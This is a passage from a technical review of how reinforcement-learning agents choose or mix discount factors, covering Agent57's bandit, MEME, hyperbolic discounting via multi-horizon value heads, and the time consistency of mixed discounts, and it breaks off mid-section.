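However, the bandit can only rank policies by what they have already learned. If none of the long-horizon policies has found the later reward, they all score 1 and the scores don't favour the longer horizon. The bandit's choices also affect what each policy learns next, because Agent57 trains each policy only on the episodes it played. Short-horizon policies tend to improve sooner, so the bandit could favour them early and leave the long-horizon policies with too little data to train well.

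The random choices limit this effect because they give every arm at least one episode in 64 on average. If episodes are equally long, that is about 1.2 billion frames in a run of 78 billion, six times as many as Xu and colleagues used for an entire meta-gradient run. The policies also share network weights, so experience from one can help another.

An undiscounted criterion can also make an agent more patient than some designers would want. In the game James Bond, an agent without the bandit learned to finish the game with about 30,000 points. With the bandit, which chose policies with very high discount factors, the agent learned to delay the end of the game and collected about 140,000. A designer who cares only about the score should want this result, but if the designer wanted the agent to complete its mission, the agent's revealed time preference would be more patient than intended.

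### Results with and without the bandit

The James Bond comparison comes from a second set of experiments, in which Badia and colleagues added the bandit to R2D2, the agent on which Never Give Up was built. R2D2 is a descendant of DQN with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It has no novelty reward, so the policies in the bandit version differ only in γ. The researchers compared this version, R2D2 (bandit), with R2D2 (Retrace), which uses the same training loss but a single discount factor.

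The scores below are percentages of human level. The capped mean counts any score above 100 per cent as 100, so it shows how far an agent falls short on its worst games. The last column gives the score at the fifth percentile of the 57 games.

| Agent | Games above human | Capped mean | Median | Fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up | 51 | 95.07 | 1,360 | 64 |
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 52 | 94.20 | 1,458 | 48 |
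| R2D2 (bandit) | 54 | 96.93 | 2,358 | 93 |
| Agent57 | 57 | 100.00 | 1,933 | 117 |

Agent57 beats the human benchmark on six more games than Never Give Up, but it also has separate networks, higher discount factors and a longer training window, so the improvement can't be credited to the bandit alone. Comparing R2D2 with and without the bandit is a cleaner test of adaptive discounting. With the bandit, R2D2 exceeds human level on 54 games instead of 52, and its capped mean score rises from 94.20 to 96.93.

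The two extra games are Skiing, which accounts for just over half of the rise in the capped mean, and Solaris, which accounts for a third. Small improvements on Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge make up the rest.

The evidence from Solaris is ambiguous. Badia and colleagues separately tested R2D2 (Retrace) with a longer training window, so that the recurrent network learned from 160 steps at a time instead of 80. This alone raised its score on Solaris from 6,566 to 52,501, far above the human score of 12,327. A fixed discount factor of 0.9999 gave only 14,815. If R2D2 (bandit) also had the longer window, choosing its discount factor may have contributed little to its score of 67,306.

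The median rose from 1,458 to 2,358, much more than the capped mean did, which suggests that the bandit also helped on games where R2D2 was already far above human level. The original R2D2, which used a different training loss, had a median of 1,936, so only part of that rise is an improvement over the original. R2D2 (bandit) also has a higher median than Agent57. Choosing a discount factor therefore seems to help on games with frequent rewards, while the novelty reward may hurt performance on them.

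### Skiing and the highest discount

In Skiing, the player must ski downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time. To learn not to miss an early gate, an agent must connect the miss with a reward that comes much later. Random play scores −17,098, the human benchmark is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272.

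| Agent | Discount factors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up | 0.99 to 0.997 | −24,271 |
| R2D2 (Retrace) | Usual fixed value | −14,576 |
| R2D2 (Retrace), longer window | Usual fixed value | −10,784 |
| R2D2 (Retrace), high discount | Fixed at 0.9999 | −4,596 |
| Agent57 | 0.99 to 0.9999 | −4,203 |
| R2D2 (bandit) | Chosen by the bandit | −3,851 |

The longer horizon clearly matters here. Fixing γ at 0.9999, without a bandit, removed most of R2D2's shortfall. Badia and colleagues write that this setting surpasses the human benchmark, but the score in their table is slightly below it.

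The Agent57 paper reports that γ = 0.9999 was not used for every game because it made R2D2 very unstable across the full set and reduced its final performance. The paper lists scores for only ten games, and these show no general collapse. The agent with γ fixed at 0.9999 did better than the longer-window agent on four of them, equally well on three and worse on three, with a large loss only on Solaris. The case for choosing γ separately for each game therefore depends mostly on the paper's description of the other 47.

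Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of play. Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor, which makes returns noisier. The bandit settled on a high discount factor soon after the agent began to learn the game, so it did not cause the delay. Agent57's final score on Skiing beat the human score by only 134 points, with a standard deviation of 608 over six runs.

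### Which arms won

Agent57's reported scores come from a separate evaluator, which has its own bandit and plays the arm that bandit ranks highest. Badia and colleagues plotted the top-ranked arm during training. On Skiing, it soon had a high discount factor. On Hero, it generally had a high β and a low γ throughout. On Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, exploratory arms with short horizons ranked highest at first, and arms with longer horizons and less weight on novelty ranked highest later.

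This last pattern resembles annealing, except that scores determine the pace instead of an engineer's schedule. But it doesn't clearly show that a longer horizon became better as the agent improved, because β and γ change together across most of the arms. When the preferred arm moves from β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99 to β = 0 and γ = 0.9999, the agent may have needed a longer horizon, or it may have stopped benefiting from novelty. Only a move within the first eight arms would clearly be due to the discount.

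Results from agents without the novelty reward help separate the two explanations. On Beam Rider, R2D2 (Retrace) scored about 350,000 with γ fixed at 0.9999, compared with 287,000 for the longer-window agent at the usual discount. On James Bond, R2D2 (bandit) scored 158,000 on average, compared with 33,000 for R2D2 (Retrace). A longer horizon therefore seems useful on these two games even without the novelty reward.

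The results on Hero suggest the opposite. Agent57 averaged 115,000 there, though with large differences between runs. R2D2 (Retrace) scored 55,000, and R2D2 (bandit), which adds a choice of discounts, scored 49,000. If the winning arm was good because of its low γ, R2D2 (bandit) should have benefited from choosing a low γ too. The arm's high novelty weight is a more likely reason, and Agent57 probably selected the low γ only because it was paired with that weight.

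The evaluator may also be slow to switch to a different arm. Its window covers 3,600 episodes and it picks a random arm only 1 per cent of the time, so random choices test each arm about once per window. An arm that has fallen behind could improve considerably before the evaluator's estimate of it changes.

This matters for drift because the policy the evaluator selects is in effect the finished agent. On Hero, that policy has a horizon of little more than 100 steps and puts a large weight on novelty, neither of which the designers wanted for its own sake. Never Give Up would have used its policy with γ = 0.997 and no weight on novelty, so here selection moved the agent's training objective further from the stated aim while raising its score. The higher score shows that the policy suits Hero, but not how the agent would choose between sooner and later points in a situation where the short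 horizon was a disadvantage. Badia and colleagues did not test this.

### MEME

Agent57's main drawback was the amount of play it needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reduced this with an agent named MEME, which beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. MEME also used half as many policies as Agent57 and gave them different discounts.

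| Agent | Policies | Range of γ | Longest horizon | Choice of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up | 32 | 0.99 to 0.997 | 22 seconds | No bandit |
| Agent57 | 32 | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 11 minutes | One bandit per actor |
| MEME | 16 | 0.97 to 0.9997 | 3.7 minutes | One central bandit |

Like Never Give Up, MEME spaces its discounts evenly on a logarithmic scale of 1−γ, so each policy's horizon is about 36 per cent longer than the next. The policy with no novelty reward again has the longest horizon. The printed formula contains the maximum discount twice, which would give all 16 policies the same γ. This must be a misprint, since the settings include a separate minimum of 0.97.

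All the actors share one bandit. After each episode, an actor sends it the total game reward, and the bandit updates its rating of the policy that earned that reward. The bandit multiplies the weight of past episodes by 0.999 for each new one, instead of using a fixed window. Kapturowski and colleagues also call this number γ, but it discounts old evidence about the policies and doesn't affect how the bandit weighs early and late points within an episode.

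MEME also trains every policy on every episode. Half the weight in the loss goes to the policy that played the episode, and the other half is divided equally among all 16. A policy with a high discount factor can therefore keep learning while the bandit favours one with a lower discount factor, which reduces the risk that early success by some policies leaves the others with too little data. Kapturowski and colleagues found that the bandit's settings did not seem very important, and suspect that this shared training is why.

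When one network learns values for so many discounts, the errors of the long-horizon policies could dominate its updates, because those policies can have much larger values. In a game with one point per step, the values range from about 33 at γ = 0.97 to 3,333 at γ = 0.9997, before the agent compresses them. MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size so that every policy has a comparable influence. Removing this step made less difference than removing most of the other new components, perhaps because some of those also stabilize learning.

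On average, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames than Agent57 to reach human level. The ratio ranged from 9 on Road Runner to 721 on Skiing, which implies that MEME passed the human score on Skiing after roughly 108 million frames. It did this with no discount above 0.9997, so Agent57's 11-minute horizon was not necessary for the game where it had seemed most needed. Much of the 78 billion frames that Agent57 took on Skiing must therefore be due to inefficient learning rather than the length of the delay itself.

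Kapturowski and colleagues credit MEME's speed-up mainly to more stable bootstrapping, error scaling, a deeper network and a smoother policy. Their main ablations remove such components one at a time but leave the bandit and the range of discounts in place, so the speed-up does not show that MEME chooses discounts better. MEME's median score was also lower, at 1,185 per cent of human level after a billion frames, compared with Agent57's 1,933 per cent after 90 billion.

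### Other uses of the bandit

Later agents have used bandits with different selection criteria. *β-DQN* (2025) describes a bandit that, much like Agent57's, picks one policy per episode from a sliding window of recent results. It adds a bonus that depends on how often a policy took actions other than the one that looked best, so it can choose a policy that explores over one that scores higher. If the arms of such a bandit had different discount factors, the agent's choice of discount would depend on exploration as well as score.

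In *Learnable Behavior Control*, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) argue that running one policy at a time leaves the rest of the family unused. Their agent combines all its policies into a single behaviour, and the bandit selects how to combine them instead of picking one policy. The general form of their selection criterion adds a measure of diversity to the score. The agent surpassed 24 human world records on Atari within a billion frames.

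Agent57 and MEME use a single γ throughout each episode, so an observer could in principle infer it from the agent's choices, after allowing for the novelty reward. The framework of Fan and colleagues combines policies that can each have their own training settings. If the policies' discount factors differ, the combined behaviour may not match any single γ, even within one game.

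## Agents that combine values learned with many discount factors

An agent that has learned values under many discount factors does not have to pick one for each episode, as Agent57 does. It can add the values together and act on the total, which lets it weight delays in ways that no single γ allows. The best-known case is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has the weight

1/(1 + kt),

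and the constant k sets how steeply the weight falls. Experiments suggest that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built a deep agent to do the same.

| Steps of delay | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
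| 100 | 0.366 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.091 |

The exponential weight falls by 1 per cent at every step. The hyperbolic weight falls by 1 per cent at the first step, but by about half a per cent per step after 100 steps and by less than a tenth of a per cent after 1,000.

This changing rate makes bootstrapping difficult because each delay would need a different discount factor, so no single number converts the next state's value into the current state's.

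### A hyperbola as a sum of exponentials

Fedus and colleagues get around this with an integral. By the power rule,

∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = [γᵏᵗ⁺¹/(kt + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 1, for example, the areas under 1, γ and γ² between 0 and 1 are 1, ½ and ⅓, which are the hyperbolic weights at delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps. Since γᵏᵗ equals (γᵏ)ᵗ, each point in the integral is an ordinary exponential discount with the factor γᵏ. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is therefore

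E[Σ rₜ/(1 + kt)] = E[Σ rₜ ∫₀¹ (γᵏ)ᵗ dγ] = ∫₀¹ Q(s, a; γᵏ) dγ,

where Q(s, a; γᵏ) is the ordinary action value with discount factor γᵏ. The last step changes the order of the sum and the integral, which requires the sums to be finite. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks whose episodes end.

The same argument covers other curves. If some weighting w(γ) turns exponential discounts into the discount function d(t),

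d(t) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ,

then it also turns exponential values into values under d:

Q(s, a; d) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) Q(s, a; γ) dγ.

For the hyperbola, w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). When k is small, most of the weight is on discount factors close to 1. At k = 0.01, half of it is on discount factors above 0.993.

An agent can't learn infinitely many value functions, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a Riemann sum. They pick a finite set of discount factors, packed more densely near 1, learn a value for each, and add up thin rectangles:

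Q(s, a; d) ≈ Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Q(s, a; γᵢ).

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a hyperbola this way in 2009. They modelled an animal as a collection of small agents, each with its own discount factor, that vote on the next action. The collection approximated hyperbolic discounting well in simulations of experiments with varying delays. Fedus and colleagues present the 2020 version of their paper as an extension of that work. They take a weighted average of values instead of sampling among small agents, and they learn all the values with one deep network.

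### Discounting as uncertainty about survival

In 1998, Sozou gave a reason why an agent might discount hyperbolically even if it did not mind waiting. If an episode can end at any moment with a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ when γ = e^(−λ). An agent that knows λ and wants to maximize its reward should therefore discount future rewards exponentially.

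If the agent does not know λ, it has to average the survival chance over the values that λ might have. Suppose these follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so low rates are more likely than high ones. The average is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

A different belief about the rate gives a different discount curve. For instance, if every rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight at time t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

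The hyperbola flattens because survival is evidence that the risk is low. At k = 0.05, the expected hazard rate starts at 5 per cent per step, but an agent that has survived 100 steps should expect a rate of only k/(1 + 100k), or 0.8 per cent. Under this interpretation, a designer could want an agent to discount hyperbolically without wanting it to be impatient, although the same flattening can make the agent's preferences reverse as a reward gets closer.

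### One policy or several

The identity holds if every value in the sum is for the same fixed policy, and the total is then that policy's hyperbolic value. Q-learning, however, computes its targets as if the agent will take the best next action, which depends on γ. Heads with different discount factors may therefore learn values for different policies.

Suppose an agent averages the value estimates of two heads, one with γ = 0.99 and the other with γ = 0.999, and faces the earlier choice between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 2 after 100.

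| Behaviour assumed | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sooner reward | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.947 |
| Take the later reward | 0.732 | 1.810 | 1.271 |
| Each head's own best choice | 0.904 | 1.810 | 1.357 |

The agent cannot take both rewards, so nothing it can do achieves the value in the bottom row. Suppose that just before this choice, it could take an immediate reward of 1.3 instead. Under its own averaged discounting, the choice is worth at most 1.271, so it should accept. With separate targets, however, it values the choice at 1.357 and declines.

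The error can only be an overestimate, because the average of each head's maximum is never less than the maximum of the average. An agent can avoid it by having every head evaluate the action with the highest combined value, so that all heads estimate values for the same policy.

Fedus and colleagues derive their identity for a single policy π. They say the heads learn by standard Q-learning but do not write out the heads' target. If each head's target uses that head's own maximum, as in standard Q-learning, the sum of accurate values is only an upper bound on the best hyperbolic value and may not be the value of any policy.

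### Pathworld

Their first experiment avoids this problem because the agent decides only once. In Pathworld, it chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i. During training there is no risk of dying, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05. At test time rewards are not discounted, but the agent may die before it reaches the reward. Each episode's hazard rate is unknown and drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 0.05.

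The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The next table, calculated from these formulas, compares it with the exponentially discounted values iγ^(i²).

| Path | Length | True value | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.975 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.39 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 1.76 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 0.57 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
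| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

No exponential column matches the true values. In the experiment, the hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002 across the paths, while the errors of five exponential agents ranged from 0.566 to 2.809.

These errors reduce the value the agent obtains by less than their size suggests. An agent with γ = 0.975 chooses path 4, which is as good as any. One with γ = 0.99 chooses path 7 if it is available and loses about 9 per cent of the best possible value, and one with γ = 0.95 chooses path 3 and loses 7 per cent. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a tuned γ can choose the right path, but point out that it would choose badly if that path were unavailable or it had to make other trade-offs.

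The hyperbolic agent's advantage also shrank when its assumed distribution of risk was wrong. Doubling k to 0.1 raised its error to 0.493, and halving it to 0.025 raised it to 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent. When the hazard rate came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975.

### Atari and the auxiliary task

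Fedus and colleagues added the method to Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that combines several improvements. One shared network encodes the state, and a small output head for each discount factor computes action values from that encoding. Their agent, Hyper-Rainbow, chooses actions using the hyperbolic sum of these values. It beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three seeds per game.

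Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns values with many discount factors and acts on a mixture of them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same values but chooses actions with one exponential head. It performed nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow on the 19 games, and the difference was not significant. Most of Hyper-Rainbow's gain therefore seems to come from learning many horizons as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that improves the shared layers, as STACX's auxiliary heads were meant to do.

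The comparison is weaker evidence about hyperbolic discounting itself. Multi-Rainbow's listed settings are ten discount factors, with a maximum of 0.99, and k = 0.01. At that k, 63 per cent of the hyperbola's weight is on discount factors above 0.99. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same discount factors, its mixture lacked the long tail that distinguishes a hyperbola from an exponential. No average of exponential curves with γ at or below 0.99 can fall more slowly than the curve for 0.99, so the "hyperbolic" agent would, if anything, have discounted future rewards more steeply than the exponential one.

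In the choice between 1 and 2, a true hyperbola with k = 0.01 makes the sooner reward worth 0.909 and the later one worth 1, so the agent should wait. But the sooner reward is worth more under every discount factor below 0.9923, and so under any average of them. Lowering the largest discount factor also increased the error in Pathworld: with k = 0.05, a change from 0.999 to 0.99 raised it from 0.002 to 0.233. Fedus and colleagues capped the largest discount factor to keep learning stable. They also note that Atari games contain little of the uncertain risk that would favour a hyperbolic agent.

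Multi-Rainbow, which learns values for many horizons as an auxiliary task, had a higher average score than Rainbow on 39 of the 60 games, a lower one on 18 and an equal one on 3. On Seaquest it averaged 64,985 against Rainbow's 11,792, while on Private Eye it averaged 889 against 21,591. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each game was run with only three seeds.

Adding many horizons also improved C51, a simpler agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns and that Rainbow builds on, in 9 of 10 games. The extra heads worked well with targets that add up several observed rewards, but less well with prioritized replay, in which the agent trains more often on past experiences where its predictions were poor. Adding prioritized replay to the multi-horizon C51 lowered performance on 4 of the 10 games.

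The likely reason is that the program set each memory's priority by averaging the prediction errors of all the heads. A memory could then get a high priority because the short-horizon heads had predicted it badly, even if the head that chose the actions had nothing to learn from it. Using only the errors of the head with the largest γ looked better in preliminary runs that were about halfway through training.

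### Many horizons for learning, one for acting

Multi-Rainbow's extra values leave its acting discount alone. TD(Δ), which Romoff and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses short horizons to help an agent learn a long one, but by dividing a single value function into parts. Take discount factors γ₀ < γ₁ < … < γₙ. The first part is the value under γ₀, and each later part is the difference between neighbouring values,

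Wᵢ(s) = V(s; γᵢ) − V(s; γᵢ₋₁).

In a game that gives one point per step forever, the values at discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are 10, 100 and 1,000. The parts are the first value and the differences between successive values, so they are 10, 90 and 900. Adding them cancels the intermediate values and leaves V(s; γₙ), the value at the largest discount factor, which is 1,000 here.

Each difference has its own Bellman equation. Subtracting the equation for γᵢ₋₁ from the one for γᵢ removes the reward, which appears in both, and leaves

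Wᵢ(s) = E[(γᵢ − γᵢ₋₁)V(s′; γᵢ₋₁) + γᵢWᵢ(s′)].

A part therefore learns from the value at the next shorter horizon, which the agent can usually estimate sooner, plus its own value at the next state. The subtraction is valid only if both values belong to the same policy.

TD(Δ) can learn its parts at different speeds or with different settings, but their sum still estimates the value under γₙ. Subtraction fixes the weights on the parts, so unlike the weights in a hyperbolic mixture, they cannot change the trade-off the agent is learning to make between earlier and later rewards, though errors in the parts can still change the agent's actions.

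*Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) separates the horizons more fully by giving each one its own network. The agent has four networks, with discount factors of 0.75, 0.917, 0.971 and 0.99, or horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. All four learn from the same experience. At each layer, a network adds the activations of the network with the next shorter horizon to its own. Only the network with γ = 0.99 chooses actions.

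The connections carry activations forward but no gradients back, so the long-horizon network can use what the others have learned without altering it. Che and colleagues give two reasons for this design. The first is that short-horizon targets are steadier, because a lower γ reduces the effect of changes in later value estimates. A change 32 steps away has 1/21 of the effect at γ = 0.9 that it has at γ = 0.99. Across 16 games, the three short-horizon networks had steadier targets than networks trained at γ = 0.99 in all 64 pairs of runs.

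The other reason is that long-horizon losses tend to dominate the updates to shared layers like those in Multi-Rainbow. Che and colleagues prove this for a simplified two-dimensional model. MEME reduced a similar imbalance by rescaling errors, whereas Short-to-Long blocks the gradients altogether.

The agent was compared with a scaled-up version of PQN, a relative of DQN, on 57 Atari games with four seeds each. After 2.5 million steps, the agent had the better median result on 40 games, and its mean score was 106 per cent of human level, against 93 per cent for PQN. The median gain was smaller, at about 5 percentage points. The next table shows how far the agent's mean score fell when one feature of its design was changed.

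| Change | Fall in final score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All four discount factors set to 0.99 | 6.0 |
| Order of the three short horizons reversed | 7.6 |
| Gradients allowed back through the connections | 9.7 |
| Short-horizon networks frozen at their random start | 9.7 |
| No connections between networks | 10.1 |
| The three short horizons made identical | 10.9 |
| One wider PQN with as many weights | 12.6 |

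Little of the improvement comes from greater size, since a PQN with the same number of weights did much worse. The range of horizons accounts for only part of it, since setting every discount factor to 0.99 lowered the score by 6 points, less than half of the total gain of 13. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from passing features between separately trained networks, whatever their horizons.

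In simulated control of a dog and a humanoid, Short-to-Long finished ahead of its baseline in 465 of 720 paired runs. On average, it was behind during the first half of training and ahead during the second. Che and colleagues suggest that the short-horizon features must mature before they are useful.

The agent still aims to maximise the same discounted return as before, with γ = 0.99, so short horizons can bias its choices only through the features, for instance if these lack information that matters only in the long run. The network with γ = 0.99 also has its own layers, which could learn this information.

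### Mixing values at the moment of choice

Two other methods from 2026 change the mixture from state to state and use it to choose actions. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) introduces the first, a tabular agent. It was partly inspired by neuroscience, including work by Masset and colleagues (2025) which suggests that different dopamine neurons encode value over different timescales. Such neurons could give an animal several horizons at once, but the animal would still need a way to combine them.

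The agent learns ten value functions, called critics, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1 and horizons that roughly double from one to the next. A small gating network looks at the state s and gives each critic a weight wᵢ(s), so that the weights add up to 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted average,

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(s)Qᵢ(s, a).

The critics learn by Expected SARSA, whose target averages over the actions the current policy would take. All ten therefore evaluate the same policy, the one that follows the mixture, so their sum avoids the problem of each head's target using that head's own best action.

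The program trains the gating network to reduce the squared error

δ² = (r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

where Q(s′, a′) stands for the average over the policy's actions. This formula contains no discount factor, so the selection criterion treats γ as 1. It also holds the target fixed, so the gating network cannot reduce the error just by shrinking the value of the next state, as AdaGamma's γ did under the ordinary squared error.

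If all the critics were accurate, this criterion would favour the undiscounted one. An accurate critic with discount factor γ satisfies Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)], so giving it all the weight in every state leaves an average error of (1 − γ)E[Q(s′, a′)], which is zero at γ = 1. So when the gating network gives more weight to critics with shorter horizons, the long-horizon critics are probably still inaccurate.

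Samiei and colleagues first tested each discount factor separately. They then trained the agent on three grid tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each. They mention three task switches in their abstract, but a sequence of three tasks has only two.

| Task | Rewards | Best fixed horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40, with small penalties for touching lava | 32 to 512 steps |
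| Four Rooms | A jackpot worth 36 that disappears, and 8 items worth 0.5 each | 128 steps |

Across ten seeds, the adaptive agent's return stayed between 36 and 40 of a possible 40 points, comparable to the returns achieved with the best fixed discount factors. In Four Rooms, the agent always learned to reach the jackpot in time but often missed some of the small items.

The gating network was less reliable than the scores. It gave more weight to suitable horizons in foraging, and did so in all but two runs of goal reaching. Samiei and colleagues report that in Four Rooms it settled on a good or nearly good discount factor in four runs and gave more weight to unsuitable ones in five. The agent still reached the jackpot, even where an agent fixed at the same discount factor failed, so the weights alone do not explain its behaviour.

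The program also reset the exploration and learning rates each time the task changed, and it used a learning rate tuned for each task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent could detect a change and adapt to it without this help.

### Confidence as a guide to the horizon

Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, choose the mixture without training a second network. Their agent gives short horizons more weight when it is unsure which action is best and long horizons more weight when it is confident. The tabular and linear versions have five heads, with discount factors of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99.

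To measure confidence, the agent first gives each action a reference value halfway between the highest and lowest estimates from the five heads. It turns these values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives better actions a higher probability, and computes their entropy H, scaled to run from 0 for a certain choice to 1 for complete indifference. Confidence is c = 1 − H. The five heads have positions u of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, from the shortest horizon to the longest, and each gets a weight proportional to

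e^(−3|u − c|).

At zero confidence, the weights are 0.54, 0.26, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, and at full confidence the order is reversed.

The mixture affects only which action the agent takes. Each head learns by ordinary Q-learning and uses its own best next action in the target. The weighted sum can therefore combine the values of different policies, as in the example with the immediate reward of 1.3.

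Albelaihi and Altahhan summarize the mixture by its average discount factor, but warn that an agent using that single discount factor is not equivalent to the mixture. For example, in a small problem from Samiei and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the other gives 50 one step later and −50 the step after that, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². This value is 4.5 at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, but 12.5 at γ = 0.5. An equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore chooses the immediate 10, whereas an agent with their average, γ = 0.5, chooses the other action.

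A head with a small weight can determine which action the agent takes. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, and one action leads there in 100 steps and another in 101. The values of these actions differ by γ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and practically zero at γ = 0.7. If the estimates are accurate, the head with γ = 0.7 gives both actions almost the same value, so the head with γ = 0.99 determines the choice even with 3 per cent of the weight.

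The method worked best on tasks where the reward for a good action comes late. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the linear version took 204 steps per episode over training, compared with 217 for the best agent with a fixed γ. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the figures were 193 and 197. These comparisons favor the fixed agents, because their γ was chosen after seeing the results. On each of the other six tasks, at least one fixed agent did better than the mixture.

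Albelaihi and Altahhan also tested a deep version with three heads, based on DDQN. It had the best average return on all three tasks. The scores below are average returns per episode over 300 episodes and ten seeds, calculated from the reported totals.

| Agent | CartPole | Acrobot | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(γ_H) with DDQN | 135 | −116 | −184 |
| DDQN, fixed γ | 127 | −126 | −198 |
| γ raised steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 | 134 | −222 | −199 |
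| Equal mixture of heads | 115 | −127 | −193 |

Of the three gains over DDQN, only the one on Mountain Car was statistically significant. That version of the task normally stops an episode after 200 steps, with a return of −200, so the other agents were failing almost every time and Q(γ_H) was succeeding only sometimes. The rising schedule did poorly on Acrobot, which is another case where annealing does harm, although this schedule started at a much lower discount factor than those of DQN and BBF and depended only on the episode number.

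On Mountain Car, the average discount factor of the linear agent rose from 0.782 to 0.816 during training as its confidence grew. The rise resembles annealing, but confidence also depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose two actions have reference values of 1 and 0.9. With the softmax setting that Albelaihi and Altahhan use, confidence is 0.03, and the two longest-horizon heads together get 9 per cent of the weight. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the values become 10 and 9, confidence rises to 0.87, and the two heads' share rises to 71 per cent. For an agent with a fixed γ, this scaling would not change the best policy.

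## Whether mixed discount factors give consistent choices over time

An agent that combines several discount factors can plan to wait for a large reward and then, having learned nothing new, take a smaller one once it is close. Economists call this a preference reversal. An agent is time-consistent if it never does this, so that the plan it prefers now is still the one it prefers later. Agents with a single fixed γ are time-consistent. An agent that mixes discount factors may or may not be, depending on when and how it mixes them.

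### The condition for keeping a plan

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this result to agents whose discounting also changes with age. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent keeps its plans in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

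dₖ(t) = αₖd₁(t) for every t ≥ k.

For choices to stay consistent, the ratios between the remaining weights must therefore stay the same as time passes, though the weights may all scale by the same factor. If a ratio changed, two rewards could tie at step 1 but not at step k, and slightly adjusting one of them would make the preference between them reverse from step 1 to step k.

Two rewards that are now 1 and 2 steps away will be 0 and 1 steps away after the next step. If a reward's weight d(k) depends only on its delay k, the ratio of the two weights stays the same only if d(2)/d(1) = d(1)/d(0). The same holds for every later pair, so each step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ, which is Strotz's result.

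If discounting can depend on the agent's age, some non-exponential curves also give consistent choices. An agent that counts every reward up to step 1,000 and none afterwards is consistent, whereas one that always counts the next 1,000 steps is not. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential discounting as the case where two properties both hold. The first, multiplicativity, means that the weight over a long delay is the product of the weights over its parts. The second, time homogeneity, means that a given delay has the same weight at any age. The Bellman equation and consistency both require only multiplicativity.

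### A reversal from two discount factors

An average of two different exponential curves is not exponential, so Strotz's result implies that an agent using a fixed average must reverse some choices. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to its values under γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. It is walking down a corridor with a reward of 1 ten steps ahead and a reward of 2 a hundred steps ahead, and taking either reward ends the episode.

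| Steps to the small reward | Value of the small reward | Value of the large reward | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.905 | Large |
| 5 | 0.793 | 0.909 | Large |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.912 | Large |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.913 | Small |
| 0 | 1 | 0.914 | Small |

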